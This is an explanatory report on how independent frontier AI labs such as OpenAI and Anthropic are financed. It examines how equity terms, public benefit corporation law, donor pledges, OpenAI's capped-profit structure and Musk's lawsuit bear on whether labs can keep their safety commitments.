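# How Independent Frontier AI Labs Are Financed, and Whether the Terms Can Protect Safety Commitments

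## What a new lab must buy, and what investors usually get in return

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Some, such as Google DeepMind, belong to large technology companies. An independent lab has no such owner and no state controls it, so it has to raise money from outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic are the two largest, and dozens of smaller ones have started since 2024. Many make safety promises, such as holding back a model that fails a test or stopping training until safeguards catch up. These governance commitments can be expensive to keep, and funders usually gain some power over the lab. Since 2015, founders have tried a series of financing structures, from donors' pledges to non-voting shares, often claiming that the structure would help them keep their promises. Judging those claims requires knowing what the money buys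 and what funders get in return.

### What the money buys

A new lab mostly buys compute, the specialised chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $8.95 billion for the first half of the year. At least $5.93 billion of that went on training, research and internal use, a rate at which a $10 million research grant would last about seven hours.

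Anthropic also could not have funded its growth from its own earnings. In the first half of 2025 it took in $1.16 billion and spent $2.33 billion on compute. Part of the difficulty is that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must pay for chips, or commit to paying, before the models that run on them earn anything. Revenue has since overtaken compute spending, but the commitments are now much larger. The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) that Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. That last amount is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter 2026 rate.

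Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, points out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, which seems odd given these sums. The unspent cash is presumably useful in part because suppliers will more readily sign long contracts with a customer who can visibly pay.

A small team costs a new lab less than chips do. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, left the company in 2026 to start a lab called Discovery Loop with several colleagues. According to UA.News' *Jeff Dean's AI startup raises $1.2 billion*, the lab has 43 people and raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, the first sale of shares to outside investors. If each person cost $2 million a year, an assumed figure, payroll would take about 7% of that money annually. Researchers also expect shares as part of their pay, which makes them part-owners.

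Billion-dollar rounds no longer stand out much. Mirendil, a San Francisco lab, launched in June 2026 with $200 million at a valuation of around $1 billion and announced another $1 billion five months later (Rojas, *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, 2026). Another lab, no more than about a year old, also raised $1 billion (Stanciuc, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, 2026). People in the industry call such companies neolabs, meaning research-first firms, usually started by people who left a larger lab, that raise money before they have much revenue. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs in two years, which had raised $23 billion in total and fewer than 35% of which had released a commercial product.

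### What the prices assume

Investors at these prices are paying for revenue that does not exist yet. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much revenue would justify the two largest valuations. An ordinary valuation adds up a business's future free cash flows (what remains of revenue after operating costs, taxes and investment), discounted for the wait and the risk. Peterson worked backwards, taking the price as given and solving for revenue in the tenth year.

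In the reference case, the discount rate is 15% a year, the cash margin rises from minus 10% of revenue to 25% over the decade, and growth is 2% a year after that. To justify its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten. Anthropic would need $1.47 trillion to justify its May valuation of $965 billion.

Most of Anthropic's price depends on cash that arrives more than a decade from now. A quarter of $1.47 trillion is about $367 billion of cash. If that cash grows 2% a year, the cash flows after year ten are worth 367 × 1.02 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02), or about $2.9 trillion, at the end of year ten. Discounting at 15% a year for ten years divides that by roughly four, which leaves about $710 billion, or 74% of the price.

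With a more favorable 10% discount rate and 40% margin, the required annual revenue falls to $347 billion for OpenAI and $386 billion for Anthropic. But valuations have since risen, and Anthropic's reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. At that valuation, the required annual revenue under Peterson's method is $820 billion with the favorable assumptions and $3.1 trillion in the reference case. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $68 billion.

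None of this proves the prices wrong. Peterson treats them as hypothetical targets, does not claim to know what investors expected, and allows that the labs may earn money in other ways, such as royalties on drugs. The prices still matter for safety promises, because an investor who has paid for a decade of very fast growth has a strong interest in any decision that might slow it, such as pausing a model.

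### What investors get

Equity is ownership: a share entitles its holder to part of whatever is left after the company has paid everyone else, and usually to a vote. Founders and staff generally hold common shares. Venture investors generally ask for preferred shares, which carry extra rights, most importantly the right to get their money out first if the company does badly. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 20% of a lab that later sells for $2 billion. Common shares would give the investor $400 million, but a standard preference lets the investor take back the original $1 billion, leaving $1 billion for everyone else. This is one reason to read headline valuations with care. As Peterson notes, multiplying the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares can overstate what the company is worth.

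Investors usually get control rights as well. A company's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, so an investor who leads a round often asks for a board seat. Investors also negotiate vetoes, called protective provisions. Typically the company needs the consent of its preferred shareholders to sell itself, issue shares that rank ahead of theirs, borrow above some limit or change its charter (the founding document that fixes its purpose and its classes of shares). Investors who can veto charter changes can stop a lab from deleting a safety clause, but also from adding one.

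Convertible debt is a loan that the lender may swap for shares, normally on terms that reward an early lender if the company's value rises. Until the swap, the lender has no vote as a shareholder, but its claim to repayment ranks ahead of every shareholder's. Anthropic borrowed heavily in this form, which greatly increased its reported losses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* puts Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from convertible notes and similar instruments. Hardly any of that $72.4 billion was money spent. The company had become more valuable, which made the right to swap a note for shares more valuable too, and accounting rules count that gain to the lender as a loss to the borrower.

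A chip maker or cloud company can also pay for its stake in compute credits, which let the lab use its machines up to a stated value. The lab gets computing power it would have had to buy anyway, but only from that company, and the investor gains a customer as well as a shareholding. An investor can also be a supplier when it pays in cash. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Hindustan Times observed that both, like Microsoft, also sell it computing power, resell its Claude models and compete with it. An investor that supplies a lab's chips has leverage even without votes, because the lab cannot train models without them.

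Founders can bargain over all of these terms. Starting in 2019, OpenAI capped what its investors could earn. Anthropic has issued shares that generally carry no votes, and according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), their holders are mainly its strategic business partners. Investors bargain too, for instance by paying in instalments (tranches) or by promising money that a fund manager must later call in.

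### How founders lose the shares and keep the votes

When a lab "sells 20% of itself", it normally issues enough new shares that the buyers hold a fifth of the enlarged total, and the founders keep all of their own shares. If a lab has 100 shares, 60 held by founders and 40 by staff, it issues 25 new ones, since 25 is a fifth of 125. Two more 20% sales would add 31.25 and then about 39 shares. The founders would still have 60 shares, but out of 195.3, or about 31% of the lab. Each sale multiplies every existing holder's percentage stake by 0.8.

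| | Founders | Staff | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% |
| After one sale | 48.0% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| After two sales | 38.4% | 25.6% | 36.0% |
| After three sales | 30.7% | 20.5% | 48.8% |
| Votes after three sales, with ten votes for each founder share | 81.6% | 5.4% | 13.0% |

Neolabs sell about a fifth of their equity in each round. Mirendil's $200 million round at a valuation of around $1 billion works out at 20%, if the valuation includes the new money, and Flapping Airplanes' $1 billion round at a $6 billion valuation works out at 17%.

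With one vote per share, the founders lose their majority in the first sale. The last row shows the usual remedy, supervoting shares, which here carry ten votes each. The founders' 60 shares then carry 600 votes and the other 135.3 shares carry one each, so the founders hold about 82% of the vote. On these terms they keep a majority until their holding drops below one eleventh of the shares, which in this example doesn't happen until the ninth sale.

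So founders who plan ahead can raise billions and keep winning shareholder votes. They may still face protective provisions, which apply no matter how many votes the founders hold, and voting control cannot make investors fund a fourth round.

### The commitment problem

Suppose this lab has two years' cash just after its third round and promises to withhold any model that fails a certain safety test. The promise requires no sacrifice at the time and may help with recruitment. Eighteen months later, a model fails the test. The lab has six months' cash left, a rival has just released a better model, and investors will fund a fourth round only if the lab sells the model that failed. The founders hold 82% of the votes, so they can refuse, but the lab would then run out of money.

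The commitment problem is that a promise a lab makes when money is easy to raise may not survive once keeping it would mean losing a funding round. Founders may make the promise sincerely and still decide later that breaking it is better than closing the lab, particularly if they believe a less careful rival would take their place. Outsiders cannot tell in advance which founders would keep their promises, so the founders' sincerity gives them little assurance. A commitment becomes credible when breaking it would be difficult, visible or damaging enough to the lab to outweigh the gain.

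Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said of Anthropic in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". By that standard, a promise from a rich company is weak evidence. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company was about to receive some $79 billion, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Amodei argued that the stronger finances strengthened the company's resolve. This is partly right, because a lab with years of cash can afford to lose a funding round. But Anthropic also has $895.4 billion of purchases and leases to honour, and it would still have to pay its bills during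 a long pause.

Four questions help to sort the promises that might hold from those that probably won't:

1. Who can enforce the promise? If only the lab's own management can, it amounts to a statement of intent.
2. Who can amend it? A lab that may rewrite a promise on the eve of breaking it never has to break it. Some power to amend is sensible, since a safety test written in 2023 may be useless by 2026, so what matters is whether the people who hold the power gain from using it.
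3. Can outsiders see a breach? Nobody can punish what nobody notices, and most safety testing happens in private.
4. What does a breach cost, and whom? The cost has to bear comparison with the funding round on the other side of the scale. Bad press for a week seldom does.

### What Delaware law adds

Many labs offer their legal form as partial protection for their safety commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI's operating company and Discovery Loop are all public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies with a public purpose in their charters. Delaware, the legal home of most large listed American companies, created the form in 2013. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit in the charter. Anthropic's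 stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status does protect a board that wants to keep an expensive promise. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Twitter's directors could not have rejected Elon Musk's very high offer on the ground that they distrusted him, because their duties to shareholders favored accepting it. A PBC's directors have more discretion. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that a PBC up for sale need not get the highest reasonable price for its stock, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. Anthropic also warned future shareholders in its filing that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of their shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic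 leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

A board that wants to break the promise is almost as free to do so. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. The statute explicitly exempts directors from any duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help, so a member of the public harmed by a reckless release has no claim under it. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. An earlier version, Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), applied the threshold only to derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. By the time of Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), it covered every type of claim.

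The two thresholds are far apart for companies of this size. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation, 2% of the shares would cost about $17 billion, and at Anthropic's May valuation about $19 billion. Since Anthropic's Nasdaq debut, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), $2 million of its shares has been enough, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. A moderately wealthy Anthropic shareholder who cares about safety can now qualify to sue. At an unlisted lab, the shareholders who qualify are mostly founders and large investors, who also stand to gain most if the model ships.

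Such a suit is hard to win. A director's decision meets the legal standard if it is informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Owning stock in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the required interests has not acted in bad faith or disloyally under Delaware's rules on directors' liability. Bad faith and disloyalty are the main kinds of misconduct for which a Delaware charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages, so a director who neglects the mission will rarely pay any. CNA adds that there are very few cases for guidance.

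Breaches are also hard to detect. A PBC must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least once every two years, but it must publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, and the law doesn't require an independent audit.

The PBC statute sets no special majority for changing the stated benefit or dropping PBC status. Under Delaware's ordinary rule, the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power must approve it, with a separate vote for a class of shares in some cases. In the example above, founders with 82% of the votes could carry the general vote alone. A lab can write stricter terms into its charter. OpenAI's 2025 charter does so for directors' decisions, requiring directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security.

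## 2015 to 2018: a nonprofit lab funded by donors' pledges

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, which has no owners to collect profits. Its donors received no shares or returns, so they didn't stand to lose money if the lab held a model back. In that respect, donations suit a lab with safety commitments better than investment does, but OpenAI had difficulty raising enough money this way.

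### The $1 billion and what arrived

OpenAI's launch announcement named nine funders: Altman, Brockman, Musk, LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian software company Infosys, and YC Research, a nonprofit linked to Y Combinator. Together they had "committed $1 billion", of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. The announcement didn't specify how much each funder would give or when. Fortune (2015) described the $1 billion as "donated" the same day.

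OpenAI received much less than donors had pledged. In a motion to a federal court in California, OpenAI (2025) put its charitable contributions from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, based on its tax filings. That is 13% of the amount pledged, and it may include gifts from donors other than the nine who made the pledges.

Musk's payments are the best documented, because he later sued. His lawyer put them at about $45 million, according to Fortune (2025). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers put them at about $38 million in her January 2026 ruling (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, FindLaw). Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 into 2017 and paid $12.7 million in rent for OpenAI's offices between September 2016 and September 2020. Without the rent, the judge's figure is about $25 million, or five quarterly payments. If OpenAI's total also includes the rent, everyone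 else gave about $95 million. The other pledgers' shares are harder to establish, because OpenAI redacted the details that follow the total in the public copy of its motion.

The gap was so large partly because the founders announced far more than they had planned to raise. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024 show that Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce $1 billion so as not to sound hopeless, and offered to cover whatever the others did not provide. The donations compared well with the original plan. OpenAI also had no immediate use for the full $1 billion, and by the time it did, the founders had fallen out and Musk had stopped his quarterly payments.

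### When a charity can collect a pledge

American courts do not ordinarily enforce a promise to make a gift, because the person who made it got nothing in exchange. A charity can usually enforce a pledge if it shows that it gave something in return, such as putting the donor's name on a building, or that it relied on the promise, for instance by signing a construction contract. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, charitable pledges would be binding without proof of reliance, but few states have followed this rule.

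Planning to spend pledged money may not count as reliance. In *Congregation Kadimah Toras-Moshe v. DeLeo* (1989), the highest court in Massachusetts refused to enforce a dying man's spoken promise of $25,000 to his synagogue. The synagogue had budgeted the money for a library in his name, but the court held that the budget entry merely recorded the synagogue's expectation of receiving it.

OpenAI would have had a weak case against its donors if it had sued them for unpaid pledges. The announcement came from OpenAI rather than the donors, and it didn't list an amount for any of them. OpenAI also expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money, so it could not easily claim to have relied on all of it. Musk's offer to cover the shortfall came closer to a guarantee, but he made it in an email to his co-founders before they had incorporated OpenAI. Suing would also have been difficult in practice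 because two of the donors, Altman and Musk, co-chaired OpenAI.

A lab planning its spending needs to know how much each donor will pay, when, and what happens if one stops. Contributions to OpenAI averaged about $27 million a year. Musk's $5 million a quarter, or $20 million a year, was about three-quarters of that average, so losing a single donor could disrupt the lab's spending plans.

### What donors can attach to a gift

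Once a donor has paid, their power depends on the terms of the gift. Gonzalez Rogers drew on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, under which a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a charitable trust, so the charity can spend it on anything within its mission. A gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a university, creates a charitable trust, and the recipient must use the money for that purpose.

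Donors can also say where the money should go if the recipient doesn't meet their conditions. Gonzalez Rogers discussed a 2005 case of this kind in the ruling published on FindLaw. A foundation had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at UCLA, and the money would go to another Californian medical school if UCLA broke the conditions. UCLA took the gift but failed to hire anyone qualified, and the court allowed the foundation to sue.

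A donor to an AI lab could include a similar clause that sends unspent money elsewhere if the lab stops being a nonprofit. OpenAI says its tax filings and audited accounts recorded no restricted gifts.

### The founding promises and the fight over control

OpenAI promised in its founding certificate that its technology would benefit the public and that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing the code so that anyone can use it. The certificate also stated that OpenAI was not organised for anyone's private gain. The founders had agreed among themselves that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

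By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for their goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI later said they had expected to need billions of dollars a year, largely for compute. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit affiliate, which raised the question of who would control it.

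Musk used his donations as leverage. On 20 September 2017 he told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent similar assurances. Brockman's private notes from that November, quoted in the ruling on FindLaw, were less reassuring. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp here is, loosely, a public benefit corporation.)

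This looks bad for Brockman, but Musk was not acting only to protect the charity. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, in early 2018 he proposed taking control himself, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by folding OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018 but agreed to keep donating and advising, and he contributed just under $10 million more in rent. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that offered investors capped returns.

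### The 2018 Charter

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI warned that a race to build AGI could leave no time for safety precautions, and promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

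OpenAI had no investors to repay, so making this promise required little sacrifice. But it kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values, cared enough about safety and was close enough to succeeding. People who have spent years competing with a rival will probably find reasons to doubt at least one of these. The Charter didn't provide for an outside party to decide, and it gave the rival no right to demand help.

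The clause also came too late to be a condition of most of Musk's gifts. His quarterly payments had ended the year before.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June, and filed a federal one in August. He eventually brought 26 claims against OpenAI and its leaders. The judge dismissed many of them early on, but the claim for breach of charitable trust survived. Musk argued that he had given money to a nonprofit, open-source lab and that OpenAI had used the money to build a closed, profit-seeking one.

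Musk had no written contract. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why, his lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman had been "built on trust", Fortune reported. In March 2025 she declined to block OpenAI's planned restructuring. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she did so because whether a charitable trust existed was a "toss-up". But she said that if the donations had created a trust, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025).

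OpenAI argued that Musk was not legally the donor. He had given through YC.org, a charity that took in donations for OpenAI before OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. The sponsor of a donor-advised fund legally owns the money. The person who contributed it gets an immediate tax deduction and can only advise the sponsor on its use. OpenAI also argued that the gifts were for its general purposes and that Musk had sued too late. At trial, its lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that the money came with no conditions, so Musk "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026).

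Musk replied that his two terms had been that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. He could point to the assurances of 2017 and to some suspicion at Microsoft, later OpenAI's largest backer. In March 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had responded to Altman's commercial plans with "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?"

In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about intermediaries, ruling that Musk could sue because he had advised the funds to give to OpenAI and they had done so. She reasoned that the opposite rule would greatly reduce enforcement of many charitable trusts. She left the dispute over terms and timing for trial. The ruling on intermediaries may be the most useful part of the case for future donors, though it comes from one trial judge applying California law and does not bind other courts.

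At trial, Musk wanted to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. It had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for less than two hours. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day. She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, according to Fortune (2026).

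Musk's trust claim was in time only if the three-year limitation period started in August 2021 or later. He argued that the breach was not complete, or was at least hidden from him, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the caps on investors' profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up the for-profit in 2019, Daily Journal reported.

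OpenAI had good evidence for the earlier date. Altman sent Musk the proposed terms of the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. After press coverage, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". His best answer was that the change had been gradual and OpenAI had disclosed little, but the 2020 post makes it hard to believe that he suspected nothing for another year.

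The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. They were to skip those questions on the verdict form if they found the claims late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a lawyers' account of the case. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide the claim that Microsoft had aided the breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. So OpenAI won without establishing that its conversion was lawful, and Musk's statement that its leaders stole a charity remains an allegation.

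Musk said he would appeal. The Miami Herald reported the judge's warning that he might struggle to win, since the date was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer. The appeal also had to wait because other claims in the case, mostly about competition law, were still open. On 19 May Musk asked for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal at once. Mondaq's account, which covers events up to at least 10 August 2026, reported that the court had not granted one and that Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. (An appeal by his company xAI concerns a different lawsuit, about trade secrets.) MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge appointed a mediator for the remaining claims in July.

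### How donor funding does on the four questions

A nonprofit has one enforcement advantage over a public benefit corporation: a state attorney general can sue to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose. A donor may also be able to sue if they attached terms to the gift and act in time, but timing is difficult when a lab changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first small change may have little harm to show, while one who waits until the change is unmistakable may miss the deadline. Musk's suspicions seemed excessive in 2020, but by 2024 he seemed to have waited too long.

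OpenAI kept the power to amend its certificate. In April 2020 it replaced the promise to "seek to open source" its technology with a promise to "seek to distribute it". Donating did not entitle anyone to a vote on the change, though the original promise already left OpenAI plenty of discretion because it included the words "when applicable".

OpenAI announced the for-profit publicly, but donors had less information about the details. OpenAI moved all its employees and substantially all the intellectual property it had developed into the new entity, and Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told even Musk about the transfer of assets.

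If a lab breaks its commitments, the main penalty a donor can impose without going to court is to stop giving. That is a serious threat to a lab with no other source of money, and in 2017 it did at least produce assurances. The threat lost most of its force in July 2019, when Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the for-profit subsidiary. That was more than seven times what all the donors gave in five years, and equal to 50 years of donations from Musk at $20 million a year.

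## 2019 to 2023: returns capped at OpenAI

Donors gave OpenAI about $133 million in its first five years. By March 2019 its leaders wanted billions, so they turned to investors, who would expect a share of the profits. But a lab that built AGI might make more money than any company in history, and Altman did not think its investors should get all of it. In a 2020 remark quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, he said such wealth was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". OpenAI therefore capped the returns its investors could receive.

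### The partnership and the cap

OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019), was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the profits without managing it. OpenAI's nonprofit was the general partner through a company it wholly owned, so the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees were the limited partners.

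OpenAI added several protections for its mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the partnership's duty to the 2018 Charter came before their financial interests. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision to pay investors. OpenAI also said it would keep the Charter's promise to join forces with a like-minded rival, even if that left its investors with nothing.

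Each investor negotiated a cap in advance, as a multiple of the money invested. For the first round the multiple was 100, and OpenAI expected to offer lower ones later as the risks fell. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The rule for each investor was:

investor payout = min(share of proceeds, cap × investment)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two amounts, and "share of proceeds" is what the stake would pay without a cap. An investor who put $10 million into the first round had a cap of $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $2 billion.

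| Payout without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $1 billion | $19 billion |

The cap changes nothing below $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out when OpenAI announced the structure. The Observer went further, calling the cap "so high that it might as well not exist" (quoted in Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025, *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*).

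The critics underestimated how valuable OpenAI would become. The University of Michigan invested $20 million before Microsoft's first investment, and Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* valued that stake at an estimated $2 billion, exactly 100 times the investment. The Next Web describes the $2 billion as a "target redemption value", so it is probably the cap itself rather than a market price.

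A cap can also affect how much risk an investor wants the lab to take, but only when the investor's return is near the cap. Suppose the $10 million stake has grown to its $1 billion cap, and OpenAI is considering a launch that is equally likely to double the company's value or halve it. Without a cap, the stake would be worth $1.25 billion on average, so the investor would favour going ahead. With the cap, the investor gains nothing from the doubling and the average falls to $750 million, so the investor would rather wait. If the stake has only reached $50 million, the cap makes no difference and the investor favours the launch.

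The cap on returns would have done little to reduce commercial pressure in OpenAI's early years, when most investors were presumably far below their limits. Even investors near their limits would worry only about risks to the company's value, but much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people.

### The warnings, and who accepted them

In the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, which its for-profit arm later became, OpenAI warned investors that they could lose their money, that the company had no obligation to make a profit, and that it could put all its cash flow back into research. *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the best-known line, in which OpenAI advised investors to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI.

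Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, points out that the duty to put the mission first was contractual, set out in OpenAI's operating agreement. On paper, this was stronger than the duty of a public benefit corporation, which only has to weigh its mission against profit, but it could last only as long as the agreement did.

The first investors, including the venture firm Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, were fairly friendly to OpenAI, which called them "mission-aligned". Microsoft, which invested next, had public shareholders. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at Musk's trial in 2026 that he did not regard the investments as donations and that the partnership had a clear commercial element from the start, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*.

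### Microsoft's terms

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. It did not disclose the 2023 amount at the time. Fortune (2023) reported it, citing an unnamed source who said Microsoft would invest the money over several years.

OpenAI granted Microsoft more rights as Microsoft's investments grew. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology that fell short of AGI, and Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial that, by the end of the three deals, Microsoft had an exclusive licence to develop commercial products from OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still sell its own products. Microsoft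 could also place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI and had a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected commercialisation.

In exchange, OpenAI received custom-built supercomputers as well as money. Microsoft also took a considerable risk. Nadella said Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it was diverting scarce machines from its own AI teams and relying on OpenAI for much of its core technology. GeekWire reports that he called this a "one-way door". A company in that position would want a lot of influence over its supplier, even though the operating agreement advised investors to think of their money as a donation.

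OpenAI paid Microsoft through Azure cloud fees, a share of profits and a return on its investment. Feldman and colleagues cite a report that Microsoft had a 49% stake and a right to as much as 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its money. Microsoft therefore had a direct interest in OpenAI earning profits soon, long before any cap applied.

OpenAI's nonprofit board did keep the unusual power to decide when the lab had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI or anything after it, as VentureBeat reported. In principle, the directors could vote to cut off their largest investor from their most valuable technology. That would have been awkward because OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's machines. Crouse adds that the two companies may have agreed to define AGI in their contract as a product that generated $100 billion in profits, which would have left the board with much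 less discretion.

Accounts differ on when Microsoft gained rights to AGI itself. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) includes them in the 2023 terms, while Piedmont Exedra dates them to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The later date fits better with VentureBeat's report.

### How the limits rose

OpenAI initially tightened its caps, as it had said it would. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* notes that by 2021 Altman was describing the multiple as "single digits". Trial evidence supports this. In a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, company president Brad Smith gave a target of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, or about seven times as much. The contract's term for such a cap was a "target redemption amount".

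However, according to a footnote in the memo, the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. Four such increases would take Microsoft's target to about $191 billion. The Economist and The Information had reported the 20% rule in 2023, but the forum post found no acknowledgement of it from OpenAI. Outsiders could know for years that OpenAI was a "capped-profit" company without knowing that the caps would grow.

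The increases mattered most to the nonprofit, which was paid last. Under the 2023 terms, OpenAI had to pay out $275 billion to meet everyone's targets before the nonprofit collected the remainder. If OpenAI had a total of $1 trillion to distribute, the nonprofit would receive $725 billion. If all the targets then rose by 20% a year and OpenAI paid nothing out in the meantime, the eighth increase would bring them to about $1.18 trillion, and the same $1 trillion would leave nothing for the nonprofit. The company would have to grow by more than 20% a year for the nonprofit to keep its share. A limit that rises this fast works rather like a promise of a 20% annual return.

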